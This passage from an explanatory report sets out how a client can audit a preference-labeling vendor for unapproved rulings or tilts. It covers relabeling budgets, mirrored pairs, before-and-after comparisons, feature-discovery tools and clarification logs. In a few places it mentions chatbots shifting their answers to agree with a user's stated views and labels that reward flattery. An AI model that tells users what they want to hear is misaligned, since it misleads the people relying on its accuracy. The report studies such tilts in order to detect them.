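| Open pairs only, mild ruling | 50% to 60% | 385 |
| Random sample, open pairs picked out afterward | 50% to 60% | 19,250 |
| Random sample, open pairs not picked out | 50% to 50.2% | About 980,000 |

The formula is rough for samples as small as 17, but a ruling as strong as the one in the worked example is easy to detect by checking the right pairs. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators took about an hour to label 100 sentences. At that pace, 385 labels would take about four hours and 19,250 would take more than 190 hours. Pairs of chatbot replies take longer to read than sentences, so labeling them would take more time.

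Targeted sampling therefore makes an audit affordable. A client could have a language model search the data for pairs in which one reply is warmer and the other more accurate, then relabel only those. But the client must guess where the tilt is. An audit of warmth will not reveal the effect of a ruling about abortion, so it makes sense to spend part of the budget on a random sample, which could at least reveal a strong tilt that nobody thought of.

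The calculation also treats every label as separate evidence. In practice, one person's labels tend to be alike because they reflect the same taste. A standard correction, the Kish design effect, multiplies the required number of labels by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of labels per annotator and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike one annotator's labels are. *Rater State Bias* applies the formula to workers who share a vendor and working conditions. In its example, with clusters of 200 workers and ρ at 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has directly measured ρ for preference labeling, according to the paper, so 0.1 is only an illustration. Applied to the mild ruling, it gives these numbers:

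| Open pairs per annotator | Labels per group | Annotators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 539 | 108 |
| 20 | 1,117 | 56 |
| 100 | 4,197 | 42 |

The client needs at least 39 annotators in each group to reliably detect the mild ruling, however many pairs each person labels. Ten would be enough to detect the strong ruling.

### Labels before and after a ruling

A client that cannot afford new annotators can compare the vendor's current labels with its earlier ones. The client needs to know when each label was made, who made it, what topic it covers and which version of the guidelines applied. For each topic, the client calculates how often labels go each way and how often annotators agree, then checks whether either rate changes around each new guideline version and calibration session.

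The breakdown by topic matters because overall figures hide changes in small groups of pairs. The ruling in the worked example raised agreement on open pairs by 32 points. If such pairs were 2% of the data, overall agreement would rise by only about 0.6 points, which is easy to miss. A sudden rise within one topic is easier to see. If one occurs when the client has issued no new guidance, the client should ask the vendor what happened that week.

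*Rater State Bias*, from September 2026, proposes an audit of this kind for a different problem. It hypothesizes that annotators under sustained stress come to prefer replies that immediately validate the user, and that people with the same working conditions shift together. To test this, auditors would look for abrupt shifts in the distribution of labels (change points) around rubric updates, new model versions and changes in vendor policy. If annotators' identities are available, auditors would also check whether judgments drift during a working session and whether several people shift at once.

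The framework counts drift as evidence of stress only if it persists after the auditors control for topic, model version and rubric changes. A client looking for rulings would also control for topic and model version, but would treat the rubric change as the suspected cause of the drift.

Nobody has yet tested this framework on data. The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. The pilot would collect replies to 200 prompts from three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. It would only check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, not whether annotators' stress had any effect. Testing the prediction that most directly concerns annotators, that their preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content, would require records that only companies have.

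Comparing labels from before and after a ruling is impossible if annotators learned the ruling in onboarding, because they have no earlier labels. The replies also change over time as clients send output from newer models, and a warmer model could shift the labels without any ruling. A partial remedy is to keep a fixed set of pairs and have some of them labeled every week by a few annotators who have not seen them.

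Frequent updates also produce false alarms. Apple's vendor reported updates at a rate of 70 a year. A client that checked ten topics after each one would make 700 comparisons a year, and at 5% significance about 35 would look like shifts even if nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% among all 700 comparisons solves this but raises the number of open pairs needed from 385 to about 1,100 on each side of each update. With five days between updates, few projects would have that many on one topic.

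### Mirrored pairs

The identification problem arose because one workforce's labels measure only the sum of quality and tilt. To get a second measurement, the client writes a mirrored pair, two versions of the same item that differ only in the political side or in the user's stated opinion. The client gives the two versions to different annotators so that nobody notices the match.

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a politician. One reply tells a mild joke and the other politely declines. In the mirrored version, the politician belongs to the other party and the joke is equally mild. Annotators choose the joke 80% of the time for a politician from party A and 60% of the time for one from party B. If q is how much better the joke is by the client's standard and t is a tilt against party A, the log-odds are

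party A: q + t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

party B: q − t = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Half the sum gives q ≈ 0.90, and half the difference gives t ≈ 0.49. Shifting a constant from quality to tilt would now change the predictions, because the tilt has opposite signs in the two versions. Separating the two relies on the client's assumption that the jokes are equally good, so the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

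The same design can measure flattery. In one version, the user says she thinks she should pay the smallest debt first, and in the other, the debt with the highest rate. Annotators see the same two replies in both versions, one recommending each order. Those who value accuracy will choose the highest-rate reply both times, while those with a tilt toward agreement will choose the reply that matches her opinion. She should ask only which debt to pay first. In the original message she asked for a schedule, so changing her opinion would also change her instructions, and an annotator could switch replies just to follow them.

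Much of the existing evidence of this kind concerns models, such as the six chatbots that shifted right for a conservative Republican. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation between agreement and preference in human labels, and mirrored pairs would let auditors test it experimentally.

They also save searching, since the client writes each one to be open instead of looking for 385 open pairs among 19,000. But good mirrors are hard to write. Many political claims have no equally true counterpart on the other side, and a joke about one politician may be funnier than its mirror. A ruling to decline every political joke would pass the test, because it treats both parties alike. Warmth has no opposite side to swap, so to test the ruling in the worked example, the client would have to make one reply warmer without changing its facts.

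### Recovering the criteria from the labels

Relabeling and mirrored pairs work best when the client already suspects a particular tilt. Three recent methods are meant to discover what a set of labels rewards without such a suspicion.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses preference data into a short list of rules. A language model reads each pair of outputs with its label and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the software keeps the rules that best predict what annotators chose.

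The researchers tested this on labels with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream. From 30 pairs, the method often recovered rules close to the real ones. They also reversed the labels in a set of ordinary human preferences. A model guided by the recovered rules agreed with 61% of the reversed labels, compared with 34% without the rules. The method can therefore find criteria that a language model would not apply by default, which matters if a ruling is odd.

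The same rule can predict opposite preferences in different real datasets. Replies that put neutrality above information won 58% of the time in PRISM's value-laden conversations and 41% of the time in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models. A client could look for such reversals between two vendors' labels, or between one vendor's labels in March and May.

By default, the method discards rules relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It would discard a ruling that affected 2% of the data. To detect such a ruling, a client would have to lower the threshold or run the method only on likely open pairs.

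In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues start mainly from a list of known traits. A language model marks which reply in each pair shows more of a trait, and the toolkit compares those marks with the annotators' choices:

strength = κ × relevance

κ is Cohen's kappa between the marks and the labels, and relevance is the share of pairs in which one reply shows more of the trait than the other. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the most rewarded traits were structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16), ahead of factual correctness (0.11).

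By this formula, a ruling stands out more when it affects more of the data. Suppose the open pairs are the only ones where one reply is noticeably kinder, and annotators choose the kinder reply 90% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is 0.8. If open pairs are 20% of the data, as in the worked example, kindness has a strength of 0.16, as high as length in the Arena data. If they are 2%, its strength is 0.016 and it would rank far down the list.

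Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features without a preset list. They convert the two replies in each pair into numerical summaries of their meaning and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to represent these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active in any pair. A language model takes examples with high values of each feature and describes the feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

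The features captured about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In 60% of 5,000 cases, at least one active feature also matched the annotator's written explanation, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Across seven datasets, the method found some preferences that a developer would want to know about. In Arena, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points, and the other reply often contained unsafe content. In PRISM, asserting definite opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points, and declining to give any opinion on controversial topics lowered it by 14. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the unsafe ones in Arena.

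Labels that seem political can have another explanation. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what users had asked. Without reading them, a client might conclude that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, even though 75% of them described themselves as center or left-leaning.

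When annotators have identifiers, the method can also measure how much they differ. In Community Alignment, annotators on average strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If everyone were following the same ruling, there should be a strong average preference and very little variation between annotators. A preference that nearly everyone really has would produce the same pattern, but it would be hard to explain a fall in variation after a calibration session by such a preference.

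A client can also use the features to choose which pairs to relabel, starting with those in which a suspicious feature is strongest. Movva and colleagues selected examples in a similar way to learn individual annotators' tastes, and when they had few labels per person, these examples improved predictions more than random ones did. They also showed that a client may not have to discard biased data. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest raised a reward model's score on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss of overall performance.

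Sycophancy may be harder for this method to find because it analyzes the replies but not the user's message, and agreement depends on both. It would detect a reply that opens with "You're right" but might miss one that builds a schedule on the user's false belief without comment. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, since their numerical summaries of replies probably don't capture correctness.

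All three methods find correlations. *Inverse Constitutional AI* warns that several lists of rules may explain the same labels equally well, and that annotators may not have had any of them in mind. The identification problem also remains, so a result such as "annotators favor kindness" is evidence of a tilt only when the client compares it with its own standard or another group's labels.

### Recording the guideline behind each label

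A client could avoid some of this guesswork by asking annotators for their reasons as they work. Ruggeri and colleagues had annotators select the guideline that applied to each item, then used a fixed table to convert guidelines into labels. The annotators could not see the table or the final categories.

In a small experiment, four annotators judged whether 200 sentences from news articles were subjective or objective, using 12 guidelines. Two labeled the sentences directly, and the other two chose guidelines. The two pairs had similar agreement on the final labels. Across two batches, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 and 0.62 for direct labeling, and 0.46 and 0.58 when annotators chose guidelines. Agreement on the guidelines was lower, at 0.29 and 0.39. The two annotators who chose guidelines picked different ones for 115 sentences, but gave 66 of these the same final label.

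In more than half of those cases, ordinary labels would have shown perfect agreement between people who were applying different rules. The annotators who labeled directly also reported relying more on their own criteria and less on the guidelines as the study went on, a shift that their labels would not have revealed.

For preference data, annotators following an unwritten ruling would have no guideline to cite for it and would have to choose the nearest one. A jump in citations of "warmth" on pairs where colleagues used to cite "accuracy" would therefore give the client a date and a topic to ask about. When a guideline changes, the client could also use the citations to find the labels that depended on it and redo only those.

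The main drawback is time, since choosing guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for direct labeling. Annotators may also decide first and find a justification afterward. Ruggeri and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the categories, but an annotator comparing two replies can always see which one a reason favors.

A client could avoid this by asking separately which reply is warmer and which is more accurate, then combining the answers with its own weights. Nobody at the vendor would have to decide how much weight to give warmth, though a team lead could still influence what counts as warm. The evidence for any of this is thin, since the experiment had four annotators and did not involve preferences between replies.

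### Logs, recordings and approval

The checks so far test for the effects of a ruling. A client can also try to see the ruling itself by keeping the clarification log on its own system instead of the vendor's. Each entry would contain the pair that prompted the question, the proposed answer, who proposed it and when. Annotators would apply the answer only after a named person at the client had approved it. The vendor would record calibration sessions, and the client would listen to a sample and compare what trainers said with the log.

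Similar practices are standard advice in other fields. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, a guide for researchers who analyze interviews and texts, recommends planning an audit trail for changes to the coding rules and a process for resolving disagreements. This advice is based on experience rather than on an experiment showing that audit trails prevent a tilt.

A log can be incomplete, because trainers who know that a session is being recorded may save a remark for a private message. The client would then be worse informed than before. Approval can also become a formality. To guard against this, the client's reviewer could label the disputed pair before reading the vendor's answer. If the reviewer often chooses a different reply from the vendor, the vendor's "clarifications" are probably changing the client's policy.

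All this takes staff time and slows the work, since annotators must skip or set aside unresolved pairs until they get an answer. Recording meetings also adds surveillance to a job that already has a lot of it. Some rules are legitimately secret, such as those about the signs of AI use on OpenAI's projects, but the client should know about them even if most annotators don't.

Logs are most useful together with the other checks. If labels on one topic shift in the third week, an approved log entry from that week explains the change. Without one, the client knows that something changed outside the agreed process and needs to listen only to that week's recordings.

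### A gap does not prove intent

If an audit finds a clear gap between the vendor's annotators and new ones, and the gap began after a particular session, this establishes that the two groups interpret the guidelines differently and perhaps when the difference began. It doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead the client. Findeis and colleagues make the same point about their toolkit, which can show that labels reward a trait but not that annotators intended this.

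A pattern across many rulings is better evidence than a single ruling, but it can still mislead. If ten unapproved rulings on political topics all favored the same side, chance would be a poor explanation, since ten rulings equally likely to lean either way would all match only about 0.2% of the time. But one team lead could easily make ten honest decisions that lean toward their own opinions, which would be drift rather than steering.

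Evidence of intent must come from what people knew and whom they told. A message asking trainers to keep a ruling out of the log would be strong evidence. So would a vendor's written analysis showing that it knew of the tilt months before it delivered labels it described as neutral. Without such records, the client's best course is probably to show the vendor the gap and ask for an explanation. An honest vendor can usually name the ruling and the problem it was meant to solve.

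The client can then reject the ruling and watch the next few batches. If the tilt continues for a while, that alone doesn't prove bad faith, because the influence of old suggestions can persist, as it may have in Sherif's experiments. An instruction to keep applying the rejected ruling would be much stronger evidence of bad faith.
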